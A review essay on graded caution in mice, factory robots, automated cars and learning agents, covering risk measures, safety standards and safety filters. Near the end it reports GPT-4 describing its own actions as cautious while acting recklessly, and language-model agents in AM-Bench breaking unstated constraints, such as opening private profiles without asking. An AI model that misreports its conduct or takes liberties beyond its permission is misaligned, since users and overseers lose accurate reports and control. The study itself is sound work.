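In the mouse calculation, even an agent that could compute instantly should stop inspecting once a look is almost as dangerous as crossing. This reason is separate from a lack of time to compute, but the two would be hard to tell apart in an animal, because time usually runs out as exposure rises.

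Exposure depends on protection as well as distance. The mice that investigated a nearby cat or rat had cover or a screen to protect them, so investigating carried little risk. This may be why investigation does not fit neatly into one stage of the continuum.

The example also assumes that staying put is safe, which stops being true as the predator nears contact. An owl can't reach into a burrow, but a cat can seize a rat that has frozen in the open. When a predator is that close, the animal may have to run or fight.

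### Averages and worst cases

So far the mouse has minimized its average loss. At *p* = 0.05, a mouse with only two options should cross, because it loses 5 on average by crossing and 10 by staying. But the mouse meets the owl on one crossing in twenty, and if that kills it, there are no later crossings to average out the loss. So an agent might reasonably give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

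Conditional value at risk averages only the worst outcomes. A number α sets the share to include, so α = 0.1 means the worst tenth and α = 1 means all of them, which gives the ordinary average.

A gamble with a 5 percent chance of losing 100 and a 95 percent chance of gaining 10 gains 4.5 on average. In the worst tenth of cases, the average is −45, because half of those cases lose 100 and the other half gain 10.

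| Share of outcomes included (α) | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|
| All (1) | +4.5 |
| Worst half (0.5) | −1 |
| Worst tenth (0.1) | −45 |
| Worst twentieth (0.05) | −100 |

An agent that can refuse the gamble and get nothing should accept it only if its α is above 0.55. As α approaches zero, the agent plans for the worst outcome.

The exact definition matters for gambles like this one. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, a review, defines the measure as the average of all outcomes at or below the one that marks the edge of the worst share. Here the edge of the worst tenth is the gain of 10, so this definition includes every outcome and gives +4.5. The two definitions agree when outcomes vary smoothly.

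For the mouse, averaging over the worst tenth of outcomes has the same effect as believing that the owl is ten times as likely, with the probability capped at 1. The stop-or-proceed rule now switches at *p* = 0.01 instead of 0.1, and looking is best when *p* is between about 0.0012 and 0.06. This mouse therefore checks for dangers so unlikely that a mouse minimizing its average loss would ignore them. But at *p* = 0.1 it stays at home without looking, even though its average loss would be only a quarter as large if it looked. Strong aversion to bad outcomes can therefore make an agent less likely to gather the information that would let it act safely.

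### Risk over several steps

The review describes two ways to apply the measure when a danger takes several steps to develop. A precommitted agent fixes its level of risk at its first choice, while a nested agent applies the same level again at every step.

The difference can be large. Suppose the owl harms the mouse only if it is nearby and also notices the mouse, and that each has a 5 percent chance. The chance of harm is then 1 in 400, and the average loss is 0.25. At the start, a precommitted agent with α = 0.1 treats the harm as ten times as likely and counts a loss of 2.5. A nested agent multiplies the chance by ten at each step, so it treats each 5 percent as 50 percent and counts a loss of 25, a hundred times the actual average.

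Gagne and Dayan used the measure to study avoidance and worry in *Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry* (2022). They had already connected it with rumination in *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), where they cite the idea that people with anxiety disorders plan repeatedly as they struggle to find ways to reduce possible future threats. A nested agent would have many threats to plan for, since it still treats a long chain of unlikely events as dangerous.

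The evidence from people is more limited. According to the review, Gagne and Dayan fitted a model of this type to existing data from a task in which people make two choices in a row, and found that many of them were highly risk averse. But other researchers had designed the task to study how people learn and plan, not to measure risk aversion.

Gagne and Dayan also suggest a link with inspection. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder take longer to decide in tasks where they can keep gathering information, and earlier models described this as a lack of urgency. Gagne and Dayan propose modeling it as risk aversion instead, but leave testing this to future work.

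### Mice and an unfamiliar object

Mice in an open arena make choices much like those in the owl example. In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022) let 26 mice explore an empty arena, 60 centimeters square, for 25 minutes a day on two days. They then put a toy, usually a Lego block, near one corner and filmed the mice for 25 minutes a day on at least four more days. Seventeen of the mice had undergone a sham operation as controls for another part of the study.

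The researchers counted a visit whenever a mouse's nose or tail came within 7 centimeters of the object's center. They classed the visit as cautious if the nose was closer to the object than the tail was for the whole visit. This orientation is a looser sign of risk assessment than the stretched-attend posture, but software can score it from the positions of a few body parts.

In the first ten minutes, all 26 mice approached the object with their tails behind them. After that, some began to expose their tails and spend more time with the object, while others never did and came to avoid it. These differences were stable, as the times each mouse spent near the object on the first and second days correlated at 0.87.

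A rule that only let the mice avoid the object or treat it as harmless would leave out this first stage. Software that sorts movement into short, recurring patterns identified a cautious approach and a cautious retreat, and in mice with sham operations the retreat followed the approach about 71 percent of the time. Akiti and colleagues infer that the mice had decided how to retreat before they reached the object.

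To test what caused the caution, Akiti and colleagues put the object in the home cages of nine mice for half an hour a day over several days. When these mice met it in the arena, they also kept their tails behind them at first, but they soon exposed them and spent more time near the object than nine mice that had never seen it. The researchers conclude that the surprise of finding the object there triggers inspection, and that its unfamiliarity then holds a mouse back from closer contact.

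The researchers also destroyed the neurons that supply dopamine, a signaling chemical, to the tail of the striatum in 17 mice. These mice still began cautiously, but more of them later exposed their tails than in the sham-operated group. The lesion also made cautious movement patterns less common during inspection. Among other mice, those with a larger dopamine response to the object spent less time near it.

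Akiti and colleagues explain these results with a model in which a mouse starts with a guess about how threatening the object, a Lego block, is, based on features such as its intensity as a stimulus. The mouse revises the guess as nothing bad happens. It inspects the object when its estimate is uncertain and stays away when the estimate rises above a threshold. The threat it expects while approaching the object rises over the first visits, as it learns to associate the approach with its initial guess, and then falls. A mouse with a high initial guess can therefore cross the threshold before it has learned that the object is safe. Because it then stays away, it learns nothing more about the object and remains afraid of it.

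### Why some mice stay timid

Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, modeled the same mice as agents that plan ahead. They classed 12 mice as brave, 5 as intermediate and 9 as timid; the timid mice never exposed their tails. In the model, a mouse can stay in a "nest", which stands for anywhere away from the object, or approach the object cautiously or confidently. A confident approach yields more information, but the mouse is less likely to escape if a predator notices it.

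In the model, the mouse also expects that a predator is more likely to notice it the longer it stays, and that this danger resets when it leaves. It therefore makes short visits. Its interest in the object falls during each visit and recovers while the mouse is away, which explains why even timid mice keep coming back.

The more firmly a mouse holds its initial belief about danger, the more slowly it gains confidence. Suppose two mice both think that a short visit has a 25 percent chance of attracting a predator. One is as sure of this as if it had made four earlier visits, one of which attracted a predator, and the other as if it had made 40, ten of which did. After ten safe visits, the first mouse's estimate falls to 1 in 14, or 7 percent, while the second's falls only to 10 in 50, or 20 percent.

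In the fitted model, brave and timid mice began with similar estimates of danger for the shortest visits, averaging 0.22 and 0.28. But the timid mice held their beliefs more firmly and expected longer visits to be much more dangerous. They made only short visits, so they gathered little evidence about longer ones. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring.

Self-censoring, or avoiding a possible threat without learning whether it is there, does more harm when an animal will meet the same situation again. In the owl example, staying in is better than looking when *p* is 0.8 and only one meal is at stake. But if the owl is either a permanent neighbor or absent, and the mouse will have 20 chances to eat, the mouse loses 200 by staying in every time. If it looks once, it loses 1, plus 205 if the owl is there (5 for the exposure and 10 for each of the 20 lost meals), for an average loss of 165.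 A mouse that judges each meal separately will never look, although looking once would reduce its average loss.

Shen and Dayan also gave each model mouse its own α, using nested conditional value at risk. Timid mice generally had lower values, as expected if they cared more about the worst outcomes. But the model fit just as well when every mouse used the ordinary average, as long as their beliefs about danger could differ. Differences in α alone could not reproduce the full range of behavior. The data therefore support differences in belief but give little reason to think that mice plan for the worst tenth of outcomes.

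In the owl example, a mouse that averages over the worst tenth of outcomes acts like one that thinks the owl is ten times as likely, so we can't tell them apart from a single choice. The same problem affects Shen and Dayan's fits, which gave mice that already knew the object higher values of α than brave mice meeting it for the first time. If α is a lasting trait, a few days with the object shouldn't change it.

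There are other reasons to treat the model as a possible explanation and not a tested one. Shen and Dayan fitted nine parameters for each mouse to only four or five summary figures per mouse, after Akiti's experiment was over. They also greatly simplified the behavior. A model mouse can't switch between cautious and confident approach during a visit, and a predator is equally likely to notice it in either. Its visits can get longer but never shorter, although some real mice's visits did get shorter.

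The two models make different predictions about what happens next. In Akiti's model, a mouse that has started to avoid the object can keep avoiding it indefinitely. Shen and Dayan predict that even the most timid mouse will eventually approach with confidence, since each safe visit slightly lowers its estimate of the danger, though this could take a very long time. They also predict that forcing a mouse to stay near the object would speed up this process. Akiti's sessions ended too soon to show which model is right.

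Separating pessimism from risk aversion would take a different experiment. Pessimism is a mistaken belief, so it should fade as an animal learns the real odds, while risk aversion should keep affecting its choices. The closed-economy experiment that could separate ambiguity from imminence could also show how much caution remains once the animals know the odds.

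## Robots and vehicles that scale caution with danger

Some factory robots and automated cars already become more cautious as harm gets closer. Engineers can measure how far a robot is from a person and how long it takes to stop, whereas nobody can observe how close to capture a rat feels. Engineers can then use those measurements to calculate when each response has to begin.

### Slowing a robot as a person approaches

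A moving robot arm can injure anyone within reach. One protection is a monitored stop, which halts the robot when a person enters a set zone. Another is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track the person and the robot slows as the gap closes. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* notes that a slower robot can also stop sooner, and that slowing suits workplaces where people often just walk past.

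In either case, the robot has to be able to stop before the person reaches it. The gap it needs is the protective separation distance. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defined this in its 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066 as the shortest permissible distance between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot. The distance can be fixed or can vary from moment to moment. It is the sum of six terms:

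*Sh* + *Sr* + *Ss* + *C* + *Zd* + *Zr*

*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a robot arm moves at 2.5 meters per second and a person walks toward it at 1.6.

| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *Sh* | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 m/s × 1 s = 1.60 m |
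| *Sr* | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 2.5 m/s × 0.5 s = 1.25 m |
| *Ss* | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.07 m |
| *C* | How far a hand or other body part can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it | Left out |
| *Zd* | Uncertainty about the person's position | Left out |
| *Zr* | Uncertainty about the robot's position | Left out |

The total is 2.92 meters, most of it due to the person's movement and the robot's delay in reacting. The table's reaction and stopping times, half a second each, follow from the totals that Himmelsbach and colleagues give for two walking speeds. But an arm that brakes steadily from 2.5 meters a second and stops within 7 centimeters needs only about 0.06 seconds. If the arm took half a second to stop, it would travel about 0.6 meters while braking, and the safe distance would be nearly 3.5 meters, so the formula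 needs accurate measurements to give a reliable result.

With the same numbers, the person's walking and the robot's braking take up 1.67 meters of the gap, leaving the rest for the distance the robot covers while it reacts. Its highest safe speed is therefore the gap minus 1.67 meters, divided by its half-second reaction time. A monitored stop has to halt the robot at 2.92 meters, because the robot is still at full speed when the person crosses that line, but a robot that slows down as the gap shrinks can keep moving at shorter distances.

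| Distance to the person | Robot speed with a monitored stop | Robot speed with separation monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2.5 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| 2.5 m | 0 | 1.7 m/s |
| 2 m | 0 | 0.7 m/s |
| 1.6 m | 0 | 0 |

When a worker walks past at 2 meters, one robot stops and the other only slows. The table uses the same stopping time at all speeds, which is cautious because a slow robot stops sooner and could safely work a little closer.

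The robot can also take the person's speed into account, much as a gazelle lets a lion come nearer than a cheetah. If its sensors show that the person is moving at only 0.25 meters a second, it can run at full speed until the gap is 1.57 meters. According to Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, if a system cannot measure the person's speed, ISO/TS 15066 sets that speed at 1.6 meters a second when the gap is more than half a meter and 2.0 when it is less.

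### The 2025 revision and the stops it kept

In 2025, ISO revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, and moved most of ISO/TS 15066 into the second part. The calculation of separation distance is now in a normative annex, so anyone claiming to meet the standard has to follow it. ISO (2025) also dropped the terms "collaborative robot" and "collaborative operation", because only a whole application can be tested for safe collaboration. The danger depends partly on what the arm carries, which might be a box of paper tissues in one factory and a hot metal bolt in another.

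ISO/TS 15066 listed four ways for people and robots to work together, including the monitored stop. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the revised standard has three: guiding the robot by hand, monitoring speed and separation, and limiting the robot's power and force so that contact does not injure anyone. The standard keeps monitored standstill as a safety function, along with emergency and protective stops.

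There is good reason to keep full stops, because speed and separation monitoring works only while the sensors can detect the person and the computer responds in time. Bricher and Müller measured the delay in their own camera system by flashing a light bulb and timing how long the robot took to slow down. The delay was longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera had captured an image, because the computer then had to run most of its steps twice. If a sensor fails altogether, the robot cannot determine which speed is safe, but stopping is safe at any distance, provided that the danger comes from the robot's own movement.

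That condition does not always hold, even for a robot bolted to the floor. ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes contact in which a person can recoil from contact in which the robot clamps part of the body against something else. An arm that stops while clamping someone's hand may keep clamping it. The revised standard has requirements for moving a robot without drive power, which could help free the person.

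Bricher and Müller added a step between slowing and stopping. When someone came too close, their robot slowed to a speed at which a collision would stay within ISO's limits on force and pressure, and it kept working. This shortened a screwing task by up to 15 percent compared with conventional safety equipment. The study tested feasibility with few people on one kind of task, and the system is not a certified safety device.

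### Handing over, pulling over and emergency braking

An automated car needs a wider range of responses because it shares the road with other traffic and may have a driver who can take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without the driver's input. Drivers can use them only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original rule limited the systems to 60 kilometers an hour, and the 2023 version allows up to 130.

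While nothing is wrong, the system keeps a minimum gap from the car ahead, 1.1 seconds of travel at 10 kilometers an hour and 1.6 seconds at 60. It also has to adapt its speed to bends and bad weather. Beyond these precautions, the regulation defines three responses:

1. A transition demand asks the driver to take over. The reason may be a known event, such as the car's exit from the highway, or an unexpected one, such as roadworks, missing lane markings or a load that has fallen from a truck.
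2. A minimum risk maneuver follows if the driver does not respond, or if the car or the system fails severely. The car aims to reduce the danger to everyone, usually by coming to a stop.
3. An emergency maneuver, such as hard braking or swerving, is for an imminent collision.

The list covers two problems rather than a single scale of danger. A transition demand and a minimum risk maneuver deal with who can drive the car safely, while an emergency maneuver deals with an imminent collision. A car can therefore go straight from normal driving to emergency braking, just as a rat surprised by a cat may have no time to freeze.

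The regulation treats a collision as imminent when braking at less than 5 meters per second squared cannot prevent it. A car approaching a stationary object at speed *v* from distance *d* has to brake at *v*² ÷ 2*d* or harder to stop in time. At 20 meters a second (72 kilometers an hour), the required braking reaches 5 meters per second squared when the object is 40 meters away. At half that speed, it does so at 10 meters.

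The United Nations also uses time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. An animal could estimate the same quantity from how fast a predator's image grows, while a car measures it with its sensors. When another vehicle cuts in front at a lower speed, the system has to avoid hitting it if the time to collision is more than

*v* ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the difference in speed in meters a second, and the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The first term is the time to collision at which a car braking at 6 meters per second squared has to start in order to avoid the crash, and the 0.35 seconds adds a short delay. With a difference of 10 meters a second, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds, and with 20 it is about 2.0. The regulation accepts that the system may not avoid every closer cut-in, but forbids it to switch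 itself off when one happens.

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), each manufacturer has to present a safety case, a documented argument that its system does not pose an unreasonable risk. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that manufacturers will also have to monitor performance continuously, and that the official in charge expects the rules to take effect in January 2027. A driverless car cannot hand control to a driver, so it has to reach a safe state by itself.

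### Warning before braking

Automatic emergency braking uses time to collision in cars that people drive. Typically, the system first warns the driver with a sound or a light, then brakes if the driver does nothing and a crash is close. The warning has to come early enough for the driver to act on it.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary one at 15 meters a second (54 kilometers an hour) and can brake at 6 meters per second squared. It needs about 19 meters to stop, so the system has to brake by the time the collision is 1.25 seconds away. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the warning has to come at 2.75 seconds, when the car is 41 meters away. Many drivers would brake on their own after that point, so a warning that early will often be unnecessary.

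The system can warn on weaker evidence than it needs to brake, because an unnecessary warning is only a nuisance, while unnecessary hard braking may cause the car behind to crash. Goldfish similarly respond to faint looming shapes with slight alarm movements instead of a full escape.

Braking helps even when it starts too late to prevent a crash. If the car in the example starts braking 12 meters away, it hits the stationary car at 9 meters a second instead of 15, with about a third of the kinetic energy. The United Nations likewise defines an emergency maneuver as one that avoids or mitigates a collision.

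### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a robot arm usually removes the danger, but a car that stops in a moving lane may be hit from behind. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 meters per second squared, that driver needs about 48 meters to stop from 60 kilometers an hour and about 163 meters from 130. On a fast road, a bend or rain may keep the driver from seeing the stationary car until it is too close to stop.

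The United Nations rule reflects this difference. A system may operate above 60 kilometers an hour only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk maneuver, which lets it reach a hard shoulder or a slower lane. The rule lists the car's own lane as a possible stopping place, along with emergency lanes, hard shoulders and the area beside the road.

The rule also lets the car make a slightly riskier lane change during a minimum risk maneuver, to avoid a more dangerous stop. In an ordinary lane change, the car should not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3.0 meters per second squared, and has to leave it a gap of at least one second. During a minimum risk maneuver, the braking limit rises to 3.7, and the gap can shrink to half a second if the car is moving toward a slower lane or the hard shoulder.

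Sudden braking can also disrupt traffic farther back, because a small slowdown grows as it passes along the line if each driver brakes a little harder than the one ahead. The regulation therefore requires the car to restore its following distance without harsh braking, except in an emergency. A car that could only halt or carry on would cause such disturbances whenever the gap became slightly too short.

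### How the machines differ from animals

A robot arm responds to an approaching person in almost the reverse order that a rat responds to an approaching cat. The rat freezes while the cat is some way off and bursts into motion at contact, but the robot keeps working while the person is some way off and stops as the person gets close. The robot is the source of the danger, so stopping removes the danger, while freezing helps only if the cat doesn't notice the rat. A car is more like the rat, because other vehicles can hit it and its last response before a collision is a vigorous movement.

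Animals also weigh what they would lose by reacting. A hungry rabbit lets a fox come nearer before it runs, but a robot's protective separation distance has no term for the value of its work, so an urgent order doesn't let it come closer to people. The distance also doesn't shrink after years without an accident, whereas mice respond less to an expanding disc within a few trials. Leaving out these factors makes the robot easier to certify, but can make it needlessly slow where the danger is small.

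Most of the engineered systems have nothing like inspection, although a look that takes little effort can be more useful than either halting or carrying on. They watch constantly but seldom act to learn more. For example, an automated car that plans an ordinary lane change and sees nothing behind it relies on a pessimistic assumption instead of a closer look. The United Nations rule requires it to assume that a vehicle is just beyond the range of its rear sensors, traveling 30 kilometers an hour above the speed limit, up to a maximum of 160.

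Himmelsbach and colleagues came closer to inspection by attaching a thermal camera to a robot. Ordinary sensors don't distinguish a self-driving cart from a person, so the robot slows down for both. The researchers proposed setting *Sh*, the distance the person walks, to zero in the safety distance calculation unless the camera detects something warmer than 24 degrees Celsius. In their example, the robot could then keep working at full speed until a cart was 1.32 meters away instead of 2.92.

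Missing a person is a more serious mistake than taking a cart's hot motor for one, which only slows the robot unnecessarily. When the camera misses a person, the robot reserves no space for that person's approach. A camera with a narrow field of view distinguished a person from an empty room at up to 4 meters, compared with only about 2 meters for one with a wide field of view. The researchers tested both cameras with one person in a room at 22 degrees, so a hotter workshop or thicker clothing could make a person harder to detect.

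Himmelsbach and colleagues also suggest multiplying *Sh* by the probability that the object is a person. This would be a mistake for a safety margin, because at a probability of 10 percent the robot would reserve only 16 centimeters for a person who, if present, could walk 1.6 meters before the robot stops. An uncertain robot could instead keep the full distance and slow down until a second look shows whether the object is a person.

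## Graded caution in learning agents and its limits

Engineers write the formula that slows a factory robot near people, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning has to learn any caution from experience. It tries actions, receives rewards and penalties, and comes to prefer whatever brings the most reward. It learns to wait, look or ask for help only if doing so increases its reward.

### Mice and agents in the same arena

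Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, gave mice and a learning agent the same task. Eight thirsty mice crossed a hexagonal arena full of obstacles to reach water. A robot chased any mouse it could see and blew a puff of air at it from within 27.5 centimeters. The agent took the mouse's place in a simulated copy of the arena, gaining 1 point for reaching the goal uncaught and losing 1 for a puff. Like the mice, it could see the robot only when nothing blocked its view.

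The agent, TDMPC-2, plans using a world model, a learned predictor of what happens next. It reached the goal uncaught in about 80 percent of runs, compared with 86 percent for the mice. But the mice often waited and peeked out at the entrance or from behind obstacles, and they followed the walls in about 70 percent of runs. The agent headed straight for the goal and never did either.

| Measure | Mice | Standard agent | Modified agent |
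|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a wait in the first six steps | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Average length of a run | 14.0 steps | 7.1 steps | 13.9 steps |
| Overlap with the places mice visited | | 20.9% | 86.1% |

Han and colleagues conclude that standard agents lack an instinct for self-preservation. A simpler explanation is the scoring. A run earns 1 point if it succeeds and loses 1 if the agent is caught, so if the chance of capture is *p*, it earns 1 − 2*p* points on average. At a 20 percent chance of capture, a run still earns 0.6, and waiting only delays the reward, which such agents value less the later it comes. The mice also faced only a mild penalty, a puff of air, but they waited anyway, probably because their caution evolved among predators that kill.

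The agent stores its past experiences and trains on samples of them. Han and colleagues then tried filling a fixed share of each sample with bad experiences, and a share of one half worked best. They also multiplied the penalty for capture by 200. This made the expected reward for a run 1 − 201*p*, where *p* is the chance of capture, so the reward was positive only if *p* was below about 0.5 percent. With these changes, the agent explored more widely and sometimes followed walls, but it still did not wait at the entrance as the mice did.

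The other change produced the waiting. The agent estimates *Q*, the total future reward it can expect from an action. Han and colleagues reduced the value of any situation in which *Q* varied a lot from one possible action to another:

value = *r* + γ(*Q* − α × variance of *Q* across actions)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, γ discounts the future, and α sets the strength of the penalty. When the robot is close, some moves lead to capture and others to escape, so the variance is high and the agent learns to avoid getting close. An earlier attempt, which penalized every surprising event, did not make the agent wait. Han and colleagues suspect that it discouraged good surprises, such as reaching safety, as much as bad ones.

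The variance penalty measures how much the agent's choice of action matters, not how uncertain the agent is. An agent that is certain the robot is on the left and the water is on the right has a high variance even though it has nothing to find out. So the modified agent may wait at the entrance without inspecting anything. Researchers could test this by blocking its view while it waits, since an agent that waits in order to see should then learn to stop waiting.

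The modified agent still differed from the mice in other ways. It cut through the middle of the arena once that was safe, while the mice kept to the walls. Some mice also lured the robot toward them and then retreated, which the agent did not learn to do. The agent's caution depended heavily on α, with high values making it too timid and low values making it reckless. The overlap in the table measures only which places the agent visited, and neither the overlap nor the agent's waiting shows that it was caught less often.

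Han and colleagues also had GPT-4, a language model, control the simulated mouse. The mouse walked straight in and dodged the robot only after seeing it, even though GPT-4 described itself as "moving cautiously towards the goal". They ran few trials because of the cost, and the model is now old, so we can infer little about current systems from this result. It does illustrate that an agent's description of its own caution is poor evidence of how it will act.

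### Agents that learn when to hold back

Earlier work had tried to make an agent cautious without telling it what was dangerous. In *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021), an agent saw images of handwritten digits and earned 1 point for choosing the right label. It could instead ask for help, which always earned 0.25 points. The researchers then showed it pictures of clothing, for which no label was right. An agent that relied on a single neural network asked for help with fewer than 2 percent of them.

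To make the agent more cautious, the researchers trained an ensemble, a large set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting settings. The networks make similar predictions for familiar images and often different ones for strange images. The agent drew 20 networks at a time and planned for whichever predicted the lowest reward, which is close to averaging over the worst twentieth of outcomes.

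Suppose 12 of 20 networks predict that calling a boot an "8" will earn 1 point, and the other 8 predict 0 points. The average prediction is 0.6, so an agent that relies on the average will guess "8". An agent that relies on the lowest prediction expects 0 from guessing, so it takes the certain 0.25 points.

The most cautious agent asked for help with 89 percent of the clothing images, 68 percent of the letters, and about 2 percent of the ordinary digits. The letters it tried to label itself mostly looked like digits, such as *o* and *s*. When it had to find one plan for all the clothing images together, instead of preparing for each separately, it asked for help with only 29 percent of them.

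The agent also needed enough experience to recognize the safe choice. When the researchers trained the networks on 1 percent of the digits, planning for the worst did not make the agent ask more, because the networks had not yet learned that asking always earned a reward.

In a simple driving game, the same method produced a response between stopping and driving on as usual. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road. When they later appeared on the road, cautious agents drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles, and were moving more slowly when they did hit one. Ordinary agents almost always drove at full speed. The game was very small, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues present the method as an addition to human judgment, not a replacement.

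Caution can also keep an agent from completing its task. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) used a simulated environment where entering a fatal place ends the episode but gives the agent no penalty to learn from. They trained a memory network on 38 three-step sequences that approached the danger and 38 that did not. The agent then received a penalty whenever the similarity between its recent steps and the dangerous sequences passed a threshold.

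The agent survived for an average of 115 out of a possible 150 steps without this fear signal. It survived for 129 steps with a low threshold, at which even a loose resemblance brought a penalty, 135 with a middle threshold, and 108 with a high one. Each average comes from five runs, with spreads of about 7 to 11 steps, so the order of the low and middle thresholds is uncertain.

The agents lived longer, but their average reward for reaching the goal was almost zero at every threshold, whereas an agent that started from a known good policy scored 0.77. An older version of the fear signal, which was based on single images instead of sequences, did worse still. It penalized the agent constantly, so the agent did best by going into danger to end the episode, and it survived for only 61 steps.

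### When predictions disagree

When networks disagree, a robot can do more than ask for help. Suppose a robot arm is about to carry a cup past a vase, and five networks predict that the gap will be 6, 5, 6, 1 and 5 centimeters. The average of 4.6 centimeters is safe, but one network predicts a near miss. The arm could slow down so that it sees the real gap before it has gone far, move its camera and predict again from a better view, or look for another path on which all five networks predict a wide gap.

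Most recent experiments use the disagreement in a simpler way, inside a learned safety filter. The filter checks each action that the robot's task program proposes. It uses a world model to predict the next state, then estimates how close the robot would come to failure from there, even if it did its best to avoid failing. If the estimated margin is large enough, the filter allows the action; otherwise, it substitutes the action it estimates to be safest.

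The filter can be no more reliable than its world model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose world model was trained without examples of the car entering one of two forbidden zones. The model predicted that if the car drove into that zone, it would jump to a safe spot. A filter that relies on this prediction will let the car proceed.

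Seo and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks to predict the next state and treated strong disagreement among them as a failure to avoid. Predictions can vary because the outcome is noisy, as when every network predicts that a block might wobble either way, or because the networks lack knowledge, as when each confidently predicts something different. Only the lack of knowledge counted as danger. The researchers set the limit on disagreement using familiar runs, so that ordinary behavior would seldom exceed it.

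The filter was tested from 1,000 starting positions on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | How often the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known dangers only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known dangers and lack of knowledge | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known dangers and all variation, including noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

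Treating the agent's lack of knowledge as danger cut failures by a third compared with the plain filter and raised the success rate. Also treating noise as danger prevented almost no additional failures, and the arm left more than a quarter of its tasks unfinished. An agent's ability to judge what it does not know therefore matters as much as its caution.

The networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a simulated car on ordinary ground and then added a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks had all learned from the same data, so their disagreement stayed low in the slippery area, and the car hit an obstacle.

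Their own filter compares the world model's predictions with the sensor readings that follow. It records past errors and uses a chosen percentile of them to set a margin for how wrong the next prediction might be. It then evaluates each action by the worst state within that margin. The filter starts at its most cautious because it has no record of errors yet, and an upper limit keeps the margin from growing indefinitely.

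The filter becomes cautious faster than it relaxes. With the researchers' settings, its margin starts at the 80th percentile of past errors. An error larger than the margin raises that percentile by four points, and an error within the margin lowers it by one. Reversing the increase from one large error therefore takes four steps with errors within the margin, or about a quarter of a second on their robot, although the large error stays in the record.

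Cao and Bansal tested this on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings with each of four filters under three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. Under normal conditions, every filter rescued many of the runs that would have failed. When the arm jerked, a plain filter rescued few, while Seo's filter and the new one rescued many. When the filters received camera images that were ten steps old, the new filter rescued twice as many runs as the next best.

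In a simulation where the arm could respond freely, Seo's filter had the fewest failures when conditions differed from training. But it treated every unfamiliar state as unsafe, so the arm often stalled, repeatedly returning to its safest action without finishing. Cao and Bansal's filter let the arm enter unfamiliar states and measured how wrong the predictions there were. Like the timid mice that kept away from a Lego block, the stalled arm did not gather the evidence that would have let it continue.

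Measuring errors also has a drawback, since the robot has to make an error before it can respond to one. Disagreement is available in advance, so a filter that used both signals might do better than one that used either alone. Neither signal can recover information that the robot has discarded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter works on a compressed summary of what the sensors record. If a safe and an unsafe state have the same summary, the filter has to treat them alike.

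At each moment, these filters still use either the proposed action or the safest one, so their caution is graded only in how early they switch. None of them acts to gather more information about a possible danger, although Seo and colleagues suggest rewarding a robot for safely exploring the states on which its networks disagree, to improve the model.

### When language-model agents ask

A language-model agent carries out tasks with software tools, such as a file editor or a calendar. It can be careful in ways that a rat cannot, by asking a question, working on a copy, waiting for approval or declining the task. But it will do these things only if it notices a reason to.

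Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 48 tasks in *AM-Bench*. They blurred or removed one kind of information at a time: the goal, the context needed to reach it, or the constraints on what the agent was allowed to do. Five models attempted every version three times through each of four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage what it sees, for a total of 20,160 runs.

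| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% |

The agents seldom finished their tasks when they were given no goal. Leaving out the constraints did not reduce how often they finished, but they then broke the rules almost every time. The test was harsh because the researchers held agents to rules they had not been told. Even so, an agent could ask before opening someone's private profile, even if nobody had forbidden it. Rats take precautions where cats might be, before detecting one, whereas these agents mostly treated the absence of a warning as permission.

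Asking questions helped least when the constraints were missing, which is where it mattered most. The researchers estimated that if every agent that asked a question had received the full instructions, the share of finished tasks would have risen from 14 to 38 percent when the goal was missing. When the constraints were missing, the share of runs that kept to them would have risen only from 5 to 9 percent, because few agents asked.

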